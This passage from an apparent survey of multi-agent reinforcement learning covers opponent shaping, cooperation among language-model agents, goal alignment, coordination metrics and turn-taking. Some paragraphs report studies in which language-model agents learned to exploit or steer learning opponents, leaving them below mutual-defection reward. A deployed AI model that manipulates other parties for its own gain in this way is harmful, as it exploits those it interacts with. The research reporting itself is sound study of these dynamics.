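Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to shape other learners. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average action in the same situation. Their method replaces agent 1's advantage A₁ at time t with

A₁(t) + βγ [Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)] A₂(t),

where the sum covers agent 1's earlier advantages and β sets the strength of the effect. If agent 1 has been doing well, it learns to favour actions that help agent 2. If it has been doing badly, it learns to favour actions that hurt agent 2.

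Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 5 for agent 2, and βγ is 0.5. If agent 1's past advantages sum to 2, the new value is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 5 = 4, so learning makes cooperation more likely. If they sum to −2, the value is −6, and cooperation becomes less likely.

The derivation assumes that the other agent tries to maximise its own return and chooses better actions exponentially more often. The method no longer needs that agent's policy parameters or a simulated update, but it still needs estimates of its advantages. Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium. The term therefore keeps good equilibria stable, but it also can't move agents out of permanent mutual defection once they have reached it.

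In a negotiation game, ordinary learners demanded as much as possible of every item. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and did reasonably well against an agent that always defected.

Duque and colleagues also tested five copies of their agent in Commons Harvest alongside two agents that overharvested. The copies scored 1.63, on a scale where random play scores 0, while the best alternative scored 0.94. The researchers chose their best agent from ten training runs, following the rules of an earlier contest, so a typical run may do worse.

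*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups that adds the same kind of term for each other agent. The sum over past advantages contains only the learner's own results, so it is the same in each of these terms. When that sum is negative, the terms together favour actions that hurt the others overall, including those that had cooperated. A policy can still learn to single out defectors, but these terms don't identify them.

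### Language-model agents

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning removes language models' tendency to cooperate. Language models might be expected to cooperate more readily than small networks trained from scratch because they learn from human writing. The researchers trained several open models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games, and rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three. The trained models could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that hadn't had this training and cooperated too readily.

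LOLA is impractical for such models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment instead. To estimate advantages, they ran groups of games from the same random starting conditions and compared each game's return with the average of the others. Agents also played against earlier versions of themselves, so that they would not adapt only to their latest opponent.

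The trained agents cooperated with each other and punished greedy agents. When the researchers froze one agent and trained an ordinary learner against it, the learner couldn't exploit it. Training requires access to the other agent's advantages, but the finished agent needs only its own observations. The study covers only two-player games.

An agent can also use shaping purely for its own gain, by exploiting a partner that adapts predictably. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model agent learned to steer an opponent that was still learning. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opponent ended up with less reward than mutual defection would have given it. In another game, the agent earned 0.99 while its opponent got −0.99.

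### Cooperation through mutual extortion

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used this vulnerability to produce cooperation without any special learning rule. Their agents were sequence models, which can adapt during an episode by responding to the history so far, without changing their parameters. Each agent played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against simple agents with fixed, randomly drawn response probabilities. The researchers didn't tell the agents which kind of partner they had.

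Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, and both led to cooperation. But agents ended up defecting if they knew from the start which partner they faced, or if they trained only against another learning agent. The researchers explained this with three further experiments.

1. An agent trained only against the simple agents learned to work out its partner's strategy during an episode and respond to it in the best way.
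2. The researchers froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion: it made cooperating the frozen agent's best option while keeping the larger share of the reward.
3. They then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both mostly cooperated.

These agents don't need access to each other's rewards, parameters or learning rules, but they do need a varied set of training partners, which gives them a reason to keep adapting. Weis and colleagues tested the method only in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. With more agents, each would have to work out who caused a bad result, and pressure on one defector could also hurt cooperators.

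### Adjusting the gradients

A designer who controls all the agents' training can combine individual and collective goals in the gradients. The AgA method of Li and colleagues uses the update direction

ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_cᵀξ_c).

Here ξ_c is the gradient of the group's loss, ξ contains the gradient of each agent's own loss, and H_c is the matrix of second derivatives of the group's loss. A loss is a negative reward, so each learning step moves against this direction. The last term, H_cᵀξ_c, is the direction in which the group's gradient increases in size fastest.

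Li and colleagues give a rule for choosing the sign of λ that turns the update towards a nearby minimum of the group's loss and away from a nearby maximum. The result concerns only the direction of the update and doesn't cover saddle points, which are minima in some directions and maxima in others.

The size of λ also matters. In the two-player public goods game used to test AgA, contributing one more unit changes the contributor's own reward by −0.25 and the group's total by +0.5. These effects are constant, so the second derivatives are zero. If agents adjust their contributions directly, AgA changes each contribution in proportion to 0.5 − 0.25λ. Contributions therefore rise if λ is below 2 and fall if it is above 2, and the sign rule allows λ to be in either range.

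In that game, AgA reached an average total of 2.90 out of 3, compared with 2.81 for directly maximising the group's reward and 2.32 for selfish learning. With five agents in Clean Up, it earned about 56% more than the next best method, and it also led in Harvest. Li and colleagues then built a StarCraft II battle in which ten units fight eleven enemies and each unit is rewarded for the damage it does itself. AgA won 92.64% of these battles, the highest rate of the methods tested.

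It is less clear why AgA did so well. In the three larger games, it worked best with λ = 100, which gives each agent's own gradient 100 times the weight of the group's. In Clean Up and Harvest, the group objective also included a term favoring equal rewards, which may explain part of AgA's lead over methods without that term. Each result in the larger games comes from only three training runs.

AgA needs to know every agent's loss and control every agent's updates during training. Computing its extra term takes time proportional to the number of parameters. Methods that learn how much reward agents should share, such as D3C, let each agent maximise its adjusted reward, but AgA replaces the selfish update. An agent trained by someone else could ignore the group's gradient and exploit the agents that follow it.

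## Letting agents choose goals and agree on them

Autotelic agents, which choose their own goals, may spend most of their training pursuing different goals even when they have no lasting conflict of interest. They then get little practice at goals that require two agents, because both must choose the same goal at the same time.

Nisioti and colleagues tested how much this matters and whether agents can solve the problem by communicating. They used their own measure of goal alignment, the share of training episodes in which both agents pursue the same cooperative goal.

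### A room with six landmarks

In their main experiment, two agents move around a room with six landmarks on its walls. Each agent observes its distance and angle to the walls, the landmarks and the other agent. An individual goal requires either agent to reach a particular landmark, while a cooperative goal requires the agents to cover a particular pair of landmarks between them. That makes 6 individual goals and 15 cooperative ones.

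Each agent receives a reward when its own goal is met, 1 for a cooperative goal and 1/2 for an individual one. It can't see its partner's goal or reward. An episode can succeed for one agent and fail for the other. If one agent's goal is landmark 1 and the other's is landmarks 1 and 4, both succeed when one agent stands at 1 and the other at 4.

If each agent independently chooses one of the 21 goals uniformly at random, there are 21 × 21 = 441 equally likely combinations. In 15 of them (about 3.4%), both agents have the same cooperative goal. Both agents choose any particular cooperative goal in 1 of every 441 episodes on average, compared with 1 in 21 if they share a single randomly chosen goal.

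Many of the other combinations are impossible to satisfy. When both agents choose cooperative goals, the two goals share no landmark in 6 out of 15 cases. Satisfying both would then require covering four landmarks, which two agents can't do, so at least one agent fails.

### Raising alignment from outside

The researchers controlled alignment by giving both agents the same goal in 0%, 50% or 100% of training episodes and letting each choose its own goal in the rest. The imposed goal could be an individual one, so by the definition above, the 100% setting has an alignment of only about 71%, assuming all 21 goals were equally likely. In the tests after training, both agents always received the same goal.

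| Episodes with an imposed goal | Same cooperative goal (calculated) | Test reward | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4% | 0.828 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 37% | 0.913 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 71% | 0.917 | 0.92 |

Imposing the goal in half of the episodes produced 96% of the gain in reward from imposing it in all of them. At that rate, both agents already practised each cooperative goal together in about 1 in 40 episodes, which seems to have been enough.

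Scores also had little room to improve. The unrounded score at 100% is 0.9166, with no reported spread between runs. Agents that never failed would score 11/12, almost exactly the same, if one in six test goals were individual. If so, agents that always chose independently failed at about 11% of the cooperative goals, and those in the other two settings hardly ever failed. A harder task might have shown a difference between 50% and 100%.

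The rewards are interquartile means over 20 training runs per setting. These means leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs, so they would not show an occasional run that went badly wrong.

Even when agents share a cooperative goal, they have to decide which of them goes to which landmark. The specialization score measures how often an agent goes to whichever of the two landmarks it prefers. A score of 1 means it always makes the same choice, and 0.5 means it has no preference. Agents with more closely aligned goals specialized more. This experiment didn't reward them for specializing, whereas ELIGN rewards agents for predictable behaviour.

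But specialization can't explain all of their success. If two agents preferred different landmarks and each followed its preference 72% of the time, independently of the other, they would cover both landmarks in only 60% of episodes. At 92%, they would cover both in 85%. The agents did much better than this, so they must also have adjusted to each other or to their starting positions.

### Why independent choice made learning harder

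Nisioti and colleagues considered two explanations for why agents did poorly when they chose goals independently. One is that feedback is noisy, because an agent that receives no reward can't tell whether it played badly or its partner's goal made success impossible. The other is that the agents get few chances to practise cooperative goals together.

To tell these explanations apart, the researchers let agents choose goals independently but showed each agent both goals. The agents learned to expect little reward from incompatible goals, yet they did no better in the tests than agents that saw only their own goal. The researchers concluded that the main problem was the large number of impossible episodes, not the noise.

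The control shows that telling agents each other's goals is not enough to fix the problem, at least with this training method. It doesn't rule out noise as a cause, because seeing both goals also makes the policy harder to learn. An agent that sees only its own goal practises each goal in 1 in 21 episodes. An agent that sees both must learn to respond to 441 combinations, each of which comes up in only 1 in 441 training episodes, and the tests used only the 21 combinations in which the goals matched.

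Another comparison in the paper's appendix supports this objection. In centralized training, the critic received both agents' goals, but each policy received only its own agent's goal. These agents did slightly better than agents whose policies received both goals. Reducing the noise may therefore help somewhat, but centralized training still did worse than training with aligned goals.

The study also used a smaller room with three landmarks, but the main text contradicts itself, reporting both that the methods differed more than in the big room and that independent choice caught up with imposed goals. The appendix supports the second account. It describes smaller differences in the tests, although independent agents still earned the least during training.

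Smaller differences are also to be expected. With three individual and three cooperative goals, agents choosing independently pick the same cooperative goal in 3 of 36 combinations, or 8.3%. Any two cooperative goals share at least one landmark, so the agents never have to cover four landmarks. The small room thus both reduces the noise and increases the practice, so it can't show which matters more.

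Removing the individual goals widened the differences between methods in both rooms, which confirms that the cooperative goals caused the difficulty. Two other changes to independent choice didn't help. Memory might have let agents work out a partner's goal from its movements, but agents with memory did worst in the tests. Favouring the goals at which their success rate was changing fastest might have led agents to practise the same goals. But each agent's success also depended on its partner, so its estimates of that change were too noisy to guide the choice.

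### The Goal-coordination game

The Goal-coordination game lets agents align their goals without a supervisor. Each agent keeps a table with a row for each of the 21 goals and a column for each of 30 messages. Each entry starts at 0 and estimates the agent's expected reward for combining that goal with that message.

1. Before each episode, the algorithm randomly makes one agent the leader and the other the follower.
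2. The leader picks a goal at random. It looks up that goal's row in its table and sends a message, favouring those with higher values.
3. The follower looks up the message's column in its own table and chooses a goal, again favouring higher values.
4. The agents play the episode, and each receives the reward for its own goal.
5. After a batch of episodes, each agent updates its policy. It also moves each table entry it used a tenth of the way towards the average reward it received with that goal and message.

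A small success can quickly establish a convention, because the chance of choosing an entry with value C is proportional to e³⁰ᶜ. At first, the leader sends each of the 30 messages equally often. If one message brings an average reward of 1 over a batch, its entry rises to 0.1. If the other entries in that row stay at 0, the leader sends that message 41% of the time for that goal. After a second such batch, the entry is 0.19 and the leader sends the message 91% of the time.

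Neither agent receives a reward for agreeing, and neither sees the other's table. Since the messages have no built-in meaning, the agents could represent their goals differently, as robots from different manufacturers might. The leader chooses goals at random, which ensures that the pair practises all of them. Otherwise, the agents could align perfectly by always choosing the same cooperative goal, but they would not learn the others.

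Agents using the game reached a test reward of 0.914, about the same as agents with imposed goals. They learned more slowly at first because their messages and policies had to improve together. A sensible message leads to no reward until the agents can reach the landmarks, and they can't practise reaching them together while they misunderstand each other.

When the agents had only 21 messages, one for each goal, an early misunderstanding could use up a message needed for another goal, leaving at least two goals misaligned until the end of training. With 30, they had spare messages to correct such mistakes, and 40 brought no further benefit.

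Nisioti and colleagues tested the game with only two agents and a fixed list of goals. They expect that fixed roles would not be enough in a larger group and that agents would need memory.

### When different goals pay

Some goals stayed unaligned because the follower gained from choosing a different goal from the leader's. In one run, the leader announced an individual goal, landmark 6, and the follower responded with the cooperative goal of covering landmarks 2 and 6. If the leader goes to 6, the follower only has to go to 2, and both succeed. The researchers call this behaviour the "risky follower".

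They observed it when the reward for individual goals was 1/4 instead of 1/2. The follower could have received 1/4 by pursuing an individual goal alone, so a cooperative goal has a higher expected reward if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. If the individual reward were 1/2, the cooperative goal would have to succeed more than half the time. This fits the finding that alignment fell as individual goals became less valuable.

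In the three-landmark room, half of the goals are individual. If the agents always have the same goal and always succeed, the pair earns a total reward of 1/2 in half of the episodes and 2 in the other half, or 1.25 on average. If the follower always answers an individual goal with a compatible cooperative one, the pair earns 1/4 + 1 in the individual-goal episodes, which raises the average to 1.625. In training, agents using the game earned more than 1.25.

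These agents earned more reward because their goals were compatible, though different. The alignment measure counts such an episode as unaligned, just as it would if the agents had chosen goals they couldn't both achieve, but reward correlation would reflect that both agents are rewarded in the same outcome. Maximising the alignment measure during training would eliminate a useful form of cooperation.

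### Weighting shared targets in an active-inference model

*An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) made goal alignment an adjustable setting. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent holds beliefs about its surroundings and about the state it wants to be in. The agent updates its beliefs to fit what it senses and acts to bring those beliefs closer to the desired state. Both steps reduce free energy, which here measures the mismatch. The agents don't learn from rewards, so the model is not reinforcement learning, but the paper addresses a similar question about shared goals.

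Two agents move around a ring of 60 cells. Each has two equally desirable targets, one shared with the other agent and one private. The agents don't know where they are and have to work it out from a faint chemical signal. One agent has a good sensor and the other a very poor one.

The desires of each agent are

b* = b*_shared + (1 − γ)b*_private,

where b*_shared and b*_private describe how much it wants to be in each cell because of the shared and the private target. At γ = 0, both targets count equally, and at γ = 1, only the shared one counts.

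The researchers also varied whether the weak agent could learn from its partner, an ability they call theory of mind. The weak agent knows the strong agent's targets and sees the strong agent's position relative to its own. If the strong agent stops moving, it has probably reached a target, so the weak agent can infer something about its own position. The table summarises the results of 180 runs for each combination.

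| | Weak agent ignores its partner | Weak agent learns from its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both targets count (γ = 0) | The weak agent is slow and inaccurate | The weak agent improves, but the group does not |
| Only the shared target counts (γ = 1) | The group improves, but the weak agent does worse than in the cell above right | The weak agent and the group both improve |

The two abilities complement each other. If the strong agent has two targets, the weak agent can't tell which it has reached. With only the shared target left, the strong agent's behaviour is much more informative.

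Part of the group's improvement comes from the measure, which scores the group on whether its agents gather at the shared target. At γ = 0, each agent went to its private target about half the time, which lowered the group's score even if the agent navigated perfectly. Setting γ to 1 removes that loss without improving the agents' navigation.

The weak agent's poor result with alignment alone is also hard to interpret, because the table entry above and to the right differs in both γ and the ability to learn from the partner. But removing a target can hurt an agent that is lost. In the preprint's example, the weak agent's two targets are 15 cells apart, so a randomly placed agent is on average about 9 cells from the nearer target, compared with 15 if there is only one target.

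*An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* mentions another case in which alignment could hurt. If the agents already share all their targets, alignment has no private ones to remove and may only make the desired positions narrower and harder to find. The simulations didn't test this.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe alignment as emerging from the agents' interaction, but in these simulations they assigned the shared target themselves and set γ to 0 or 1. The model therefore shows what might happen once agents have agreed on a target, but not how they would come to agree. The researchers also chose the goal of the group as a whole in advance. A later work, *As One and Many*, offers a method for recovering the world model that a group of active-inference agents acts on.

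### Learning from a single common goal

A user can also give all agents the same goal without designing a reward for the steps towards it. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL) to do this. In battles based on StarCraft II, for instance, the goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero.

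ICRL learns from what the team actually achieves, even if it never reaches the goal. It trains two networks, one that turns an agent's observation o and action a into a list of numbers φ(o, a), and one that does the same for a goal g, giving ψ(g). The score for an action is

f(o, a, g) = −‖φ(o, a) − ψ(g)‖.

Training raises the score for situations the team later reached and lowers it for randomly chosen ones. Each agent then learns to choose actions that score highly for the user's goal. If a losing team has halved the enemies' health, its agents can still learn which actions led to that result.

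The researchers compared ICRL with IPPO and MAPPO in five battles, giving IPPO and MAPPO a reward of 1 for a win and nothing otherwise. In four of the battles, only ICRL ever won, and in the fifth it won about three times as often as MAPPO. ICRL's agents learned to stand still and shoot at approaching enemies before their first win. Later, they attacked the same target together and took on different roles depending on their unit type.

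The comparison gives ICRL an advantage because it could learn from every change in the enemies' health, while the other methods learned only whether they had won. Those methods normally receive extra rewards for damaging enemies, and Nimonkar and colleagues don't claim that ICRL would always beat them when they get those rewards.

The same idea might help agents that choose their goals independently. Suppose two agents in the landmark room have incompatible goals and end up at landmarks 1 and 3. Neither receives a reward, but the episode could still serve as practice for the goal of covering 1 and 3. Agents might then need less alignment during training. The landmark experiments didn't try this.

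### Agreeing when several outcomes are equally good

Communication before a game can fail if the agents prefer different outcomes. Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025), in *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions*, study self-interested agents in games with several equilibria. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no agent can do better without another doing worse. Communication helps when all Pareto-optimal outcomes give the same payoffs, but it can end in deadlock when their payoffs differ.

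Suppose two agents earn 10 and 6 if they meet at one place, and 6 and 10 if they meet at another. Each may hold out for the place it prefers. The Goal-coordination game avoids this standoff by having a randomly chosen leader pick its goal first. If the follower always accepted the leader's goal, each agent would earn 8 on average.

Lee and colleagues instead restrict who can talk to whom by dividing the agents into groups. Each group can agree only on a plan that is Pareto-optimal, credible and free of envy. In games where agents choose among identical resources whose cost rises with crowding, some groupings of the agents lead to the lowest total cost.

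For example, suppose four robots share two chargers, and each robot's penalty is the square of the number of robots at its charger. The total penalty is 16 with two robots at each charger, and 28 with three at one and one at the other. If the robots split into pairs, and the two robots in each pair agree to use different chargers, they reach the best arrangement without any communication between pairs.

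Agents with the same reward can coordinate through a learned signal instead of negotiating. In *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026), a separate policy learns to produce a signal called the consensus, which every agent considers when choosing its action. In the pure coordination game described earlier, agents that choose A for one signal and B for the other always match and earn 10, even if the signal is random.

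The paper also argues that the agents reach the best possible result for any given consensus. It bases this partly on the claim that every equilibrium is optimal in games with identical rewards and unique best responses. The climbing game is a counterexample. If both agents choose B, each is playing its unique best response, but they earn 7 instead of 11. A common signal can settle which of several equally good conventions the agents follow, but it doesn't guarantee that they will leave a bad one.

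### Deciding whether to cooperate at all

Sometimes there is nothing to agree on. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, trained a single agent to work with unfamiliar partners whose goals overlapped with its own fully, partly or not at all. A goal is worth pursuing if it pays the agent and is either achievable alone or shared by the partner:

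G* = G_own ∩ (G_partner ∪ G_solo).

The agent sees a noisy signal of its partner's goals. In the simpler of two tasks, both agents have to meet in one of four corners, and each corner gives an agent a reward of either 1 or 0. A square in the centre gives 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone. Ignoring discounting, trying a corner with a reward of 1 is worthwhile if the chance that the partner will join exceeds 20%.

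The method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from acting to reach it. It first learns how to pursue different goals by imitating recorded agents, without being told what their goals were. It then uses reinforcement learning only to decide which goal to pursue. This makes sense because the best way to collect an apple is the same for every agent, but whether to go for apples depends on both agents' goals.

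Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared GRILL with three other methods over 20 training runs each. In the corner task, agents trained with every method tried to cooperate too often when their goals didn't overlap. Those trained with ordinary PPO chose the right square less than 30% of the time. In a harder task, where agents collected three kinds of fruit and some fruit required both agents, GRILL agents pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time and earned the highest returns at every level of overlap. But when goals overlapped, they missed chances to cooperate slightly more often than agents trained with the other methods.

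A variant called GRILL-M also learns to predict its partner's actions. In the fruit task, this raised the average return by 5.5% when the signal of the partner's goals was fairly clear, 95% when it was very noisy, and 143% when there was no signal. So agents that can't communicate their goals can still benefit from inferring each other's goals from behaviour. In the landmark room, giving agents memory was not enough to produce this benefit, perhaps because both agents were still learning and their behaviour kept changing.

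## Measuring whether agents coordinate

A group's total reward is a poor test of coordination. One skilled agent can earn a high total while the others do nothing useful or even get in its way. In Commons Harvest, for instance, one agent playing alone earned more than all seven playing together.

Agents can also coordinate well but earn a low return because the task is hard. Cardei and colleagues had five agents share out 25 jobs on two maps, one twice as long and twice as wide as the other. On the larger map, agents trained with MAA2C earned a third less return (872 instead of 1,303) because they had to travel further. But they coordinated no worse. In each round of choices, several agents picked the same job an average of 0.07 times, compared with 0.11 on the smaller map.

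### Four kinds of evidence

Cardei and colleagues propose reporting four kinds of evidence alongside the return. The table gives examples from two tasks.

| Evidence | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Failed attempts to pick up food | Blocked moves |
| Joint task completion | Items collected | Deliveries |
| Division of labour | How evenly agents share in successful pickups | How evenly robots share the deliveries |
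| Efficiency | Delay between enough agents being in place and the pickup | Steps per delivery, share of idle actions |

To measure the division of labour in foraging, they calculate each agent's share pᵢ of all the contributions to successful pickups. The balance among n agents is then

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n,

which is 1 if all contribute equally and 0 if one agent does everything. Three agents with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% score 0.58. A higher score isn't always better. The best groups in Clean Up had two full-time cleaners, and a measure that counted only apples would treat them as idle.

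In one foraging task, two agents have to collect two items, and they can lift an item only if their combined strength is high enough. The table compares three training methods.

| Measure | MAPPO | Independent Q-learning | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.442 |
| Failed attempts | 53% | 19% | 39% |
| Delay before pickup, in steps | 1.20 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Items collected per step | 0.167 | 0.194 | 0.036 |

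MAPPO and independent Q-learning earned almost the same return, but the Q-learners failed far less often and collected items 16% faster. The return doesn't reflect these differences because it is half the number of items collected, however long the agents take.

The QMIX column shows why no single measure is enough. QMIX had the shortest delay before pickups, but its agents collected less than half of the food. The delay covers only collected items, so it leaves out the agents' worst failures, the items they never collected. The warehouse measure has a similar flaw. If robots deliver nothing, the software records 0 steps per delivery, which is the best possible score.

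Such differences are common. In the job-sharing task, Cardei and colleagues made 276 comparisons between pairs of methods and found 121 in which the returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of these, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns as the other's by choosing the same job.

Some of these differences barely affect task performance, however. With five agents and 50 jobs on the large map, independent Q-learning lost 6.6 times as many turns per round of choices as MAA2C, but their returns differed by 0.1%. Each round assigns at least one job, so there were at most 50 rounds, and the Q-learners lost at most about 11 turns out of some 1,300. Lost turns would matter more in tasks where they cause collisions or missed deadlines.

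### When agents value a situation differently

Agents trained on the same reward should expect similar returns from the same situation. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use disagreement between these expectations as a warning sign. For each agent i, they take the value of its best action, max Qᵢ, and add up the differences between all pairs of agents:

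D(s) = Σᵢ﹤ⱼ |max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ|.

If one agent expects 100 and the other 20, D is 80. A state has a Q-value gap if D exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that D would exceed it in about 10% of starting states. Checking a starting state takes one calculation per agent, so a tester can decide before an episode begins whether it is worth running.

Gross and colleagues added this filter to two ways of generating starting states. Random testing picks states at random, while genetic testing repeatedly alters and recombines states that led to low rewards. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was in roughly the lowest 5% of rewards from random testing. The table shows the percentage of failed episodes in four of the 16 settings.

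| Setting | Random | Random with filter | Genetic | Genetic with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker guides listener, separate networks | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| 2 agents cover landmarks, separate networks | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| 3 agents cover landmarks, shared network | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Knight and wizard fight zombies, separate networks | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

The filter significantly raised the failure rate of random testing in 10 of the 16 settings. With genetic testing, the harder comparison, it raised the failure rate in eight settings and lowered it in the other eight. Genetic testing without the filter found more total failures in every setting, because the filter skipped most of the starting states. The filter is therefore most useful when episodes take a lot of time or resources to run.

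Many failures have no gap at the start. When two agents with separate networks had to cover landmarks, 22% of failures had a gap in the starting state, 60% developed one later, and 18% never had one. When the agents shared a network, 74% of failures never had a gap. False alarms are also common. With separate networks, only about 13% of flagged episodes failed.

A gap between the agents' expected returns can be harmless if it arises only because they see different parts of the environment. Agents can also fail without a gap. In the pure coordination game, if one agent has learned to choose A and the other B, both expect 10, so D is 0, but together they earn nothing. In one failure that Gross and colleagues examined, both agents expected a return of around −40, and their estimates differed by only 4.5. The actual return was −83, so their estimates were off by nearly ten times that difference.

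Low reward doesn't prove that agents coordinated poorly, either. With separate networks, agents in the two-landmark task collided in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of the others. The method also requires each agent to estimate the value of each of its actions, which MAPPO agents don't do. If agents have different rewards, a gap may reflect only that difference.

### Taking turns

Agents that compete for the same resource may need to take turns, but their total rewards don't show the order in which they had access. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies turn-taking in the Honey-Jar Game, where n agents race to a jar of honey in each episode. An agent that arrives alone gets a reward of 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets 100/n, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The ideal is a strict rotation in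 which each agent wins alone once every n episodes.

A common measure, reward fairness, divides the agents' average total reward by the highest agent's total. It ignores the order of wins. Papadopoulos and colleagues propose a measure called rotational periodicity, which averages two scores for each agent:

- The waiting score compares the agent's average wait between sole wins, w, with the ideal wait of n − 1 episodes. It is the smaller of the two divided by the larger.
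- The frequency score is 1 − |t − t*|/t*, where t is the agent's number of sole wins and t* is an equal share of the episodes. It cannot fall below 0.

They compare it with an older measure, CALT, which scores every run of n consecutive episodes. For two agents that never tie, a pair of episodes scores 1 if each agent wins once and 1/4 if the same agent wins both. The table applies the formulas to three possible orders of wins.

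| Order of wins | Reward fairness | Rotational periodicity | CALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ABBAABBA | 1 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| AAAABBBB | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |

In the second row, A waits for 2, 0 and 2 episodes, an average of 4/3 instead of 1, so its waiting score is 0.75. B's average wait is 4/5, so its waiting score is 0.8. Both have a frequency score of 1, and the average of the four scores is 0.89.

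The third row, which is not among the paper's examples, shows a flaw in rotational periodicity. A wins four times without waiting and then waits for four episodes, so its average wait is exactly 1. B's average wait is also 1, so rotational periodicity treats the order as perfect. Over a long run, an agent's average wait depends almost entirely on how often it wins, so the measure shows little about the pattern of turns. CALT does distinguish this order from a perfect one, but it took about 20 times as long to compute with ten agents.

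Papadopoulos and colleagues then compared independent Q-learners with agents that acted at random. Each cell below gives the Q-learners' score followed by the random agents'. Efficiency is the total reward as a share of the maximum.

| Agents | Efficiency | Reward fairness | Rotational periodicity | CALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.76 | 0.32 / 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.52 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.20 / 0.63 | 0.13 / 0.36 |
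| 5 | 0.46 / 0.73 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.09 / 0.46 | 0.06 / 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.01 / 0.19 | 0.02 / 0.11 |

The Q-learners scored worse than random play on both turn-taking measures at every group size. With three or more agents, reward fairness didn't reveal this failure because the agents did about equally badly. Efficiency, which is based on total reward, was also lower than under random play. Both turn-taking measures penalise ties, so the low scores probably come more from agents arriving together than from agents winning in the wrong order.

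The result covers only independent learners that store their value estimates in a table, so other methods might still learn turn-taking.

### Agreement and correctness

A team can agree completely and still be wrong. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) measured agreement and correctness separately in a simulated search. Four agents looked for a target on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent estimated the probability that the target was in each cell, headed for the most likely one and could see only two cells in each direction. The agents followed fixed rules and didn't learn. A team succeeded if enough of its agents reached the target within 200 steps.

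To measure agreement, Farr and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two agents' beliefs b₁ and b₂:

½D_KL(b₁ ‖ m) + ½D_KL(b₂ ‖ m),

where m is the average of the two beliefs. The divergence is 0 if the beliefs are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap at all. To measure correctness, they took the average probability that the agents gave to the target's true cell. Two agents that are certain of the same wrong cell have a divergence of 0 and a correctness of 0.

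The table shows results when all messages arrived at once. The values for divergence and belief in the true target come from the version where two agents had to reach that target.

| Messages | Divergence | Belief in true target | Success, two needed | Success, all four needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.419 | 0.29 | 37% | 1% |
| Best guess, every step | 0.004 | 0.33 | 36% | 34% |
| Five likeliest cells, every step | 0.006 | 0.66 | 64% | 62% |
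| Five likeliest cells, only after a large change in certainty | 0.044 | 0.70 | 71% | 69% |

Sharing best guesses made the agents almost unanimous. Sharing helped greatly when all four had to reach the target, because agents searching alone rarely all found it in time, but it didn't help when only two had to reach it.

The agents in the last two rows sent messages with the same content, but those that sent them at every step agreed more and succeeded 7 to 8 percentage points less often. Farr and colleagues attribute this to repetition. An agent that becomes confident in a wrong cell keeps announcing it, and the others treat each message as new evidence, become more confident in that cell, and pass the error on.

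Farr and colleagues call a failure in which the agents nearly agree "malignant epistemic herding". When two agents had to reach the target and no messages were lost or delayed, these failures made up all of the failures among teams that sent messages at every step and about 6% among teams that sent messages selectively.

In a separate test where three agents had to reach the target, however, agreement and success rose together. Agents sent a message only when the change in certainty reached a set threshold. Raising this threshold from 0.20 to 0.35 reduced the divergence slightly, from 0.045 to 0.038, and raised success from 69.5% to 75.5%. Agreement alone therefore doesn't predict whether a team will succeed.

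### Playing with unfamiliar partners

Agents may coordinate well only because they share habits with their training partners. Researchers can check this by training several teams separately and then pairing agents from different teams. The score with a training partner is called self-play, and the score with an agent from another team is called cross-play.

Suppose three pairs of agents learn the pure coordination game in separate runs. The pairs from runs 1 and 3 settle on A, and the pair from run 2 settles on B. The table shows what each agent earns with each possible partner.

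| | Partner from run 1 | Partner from run 2 | Partner from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from run 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent from run 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent from run 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

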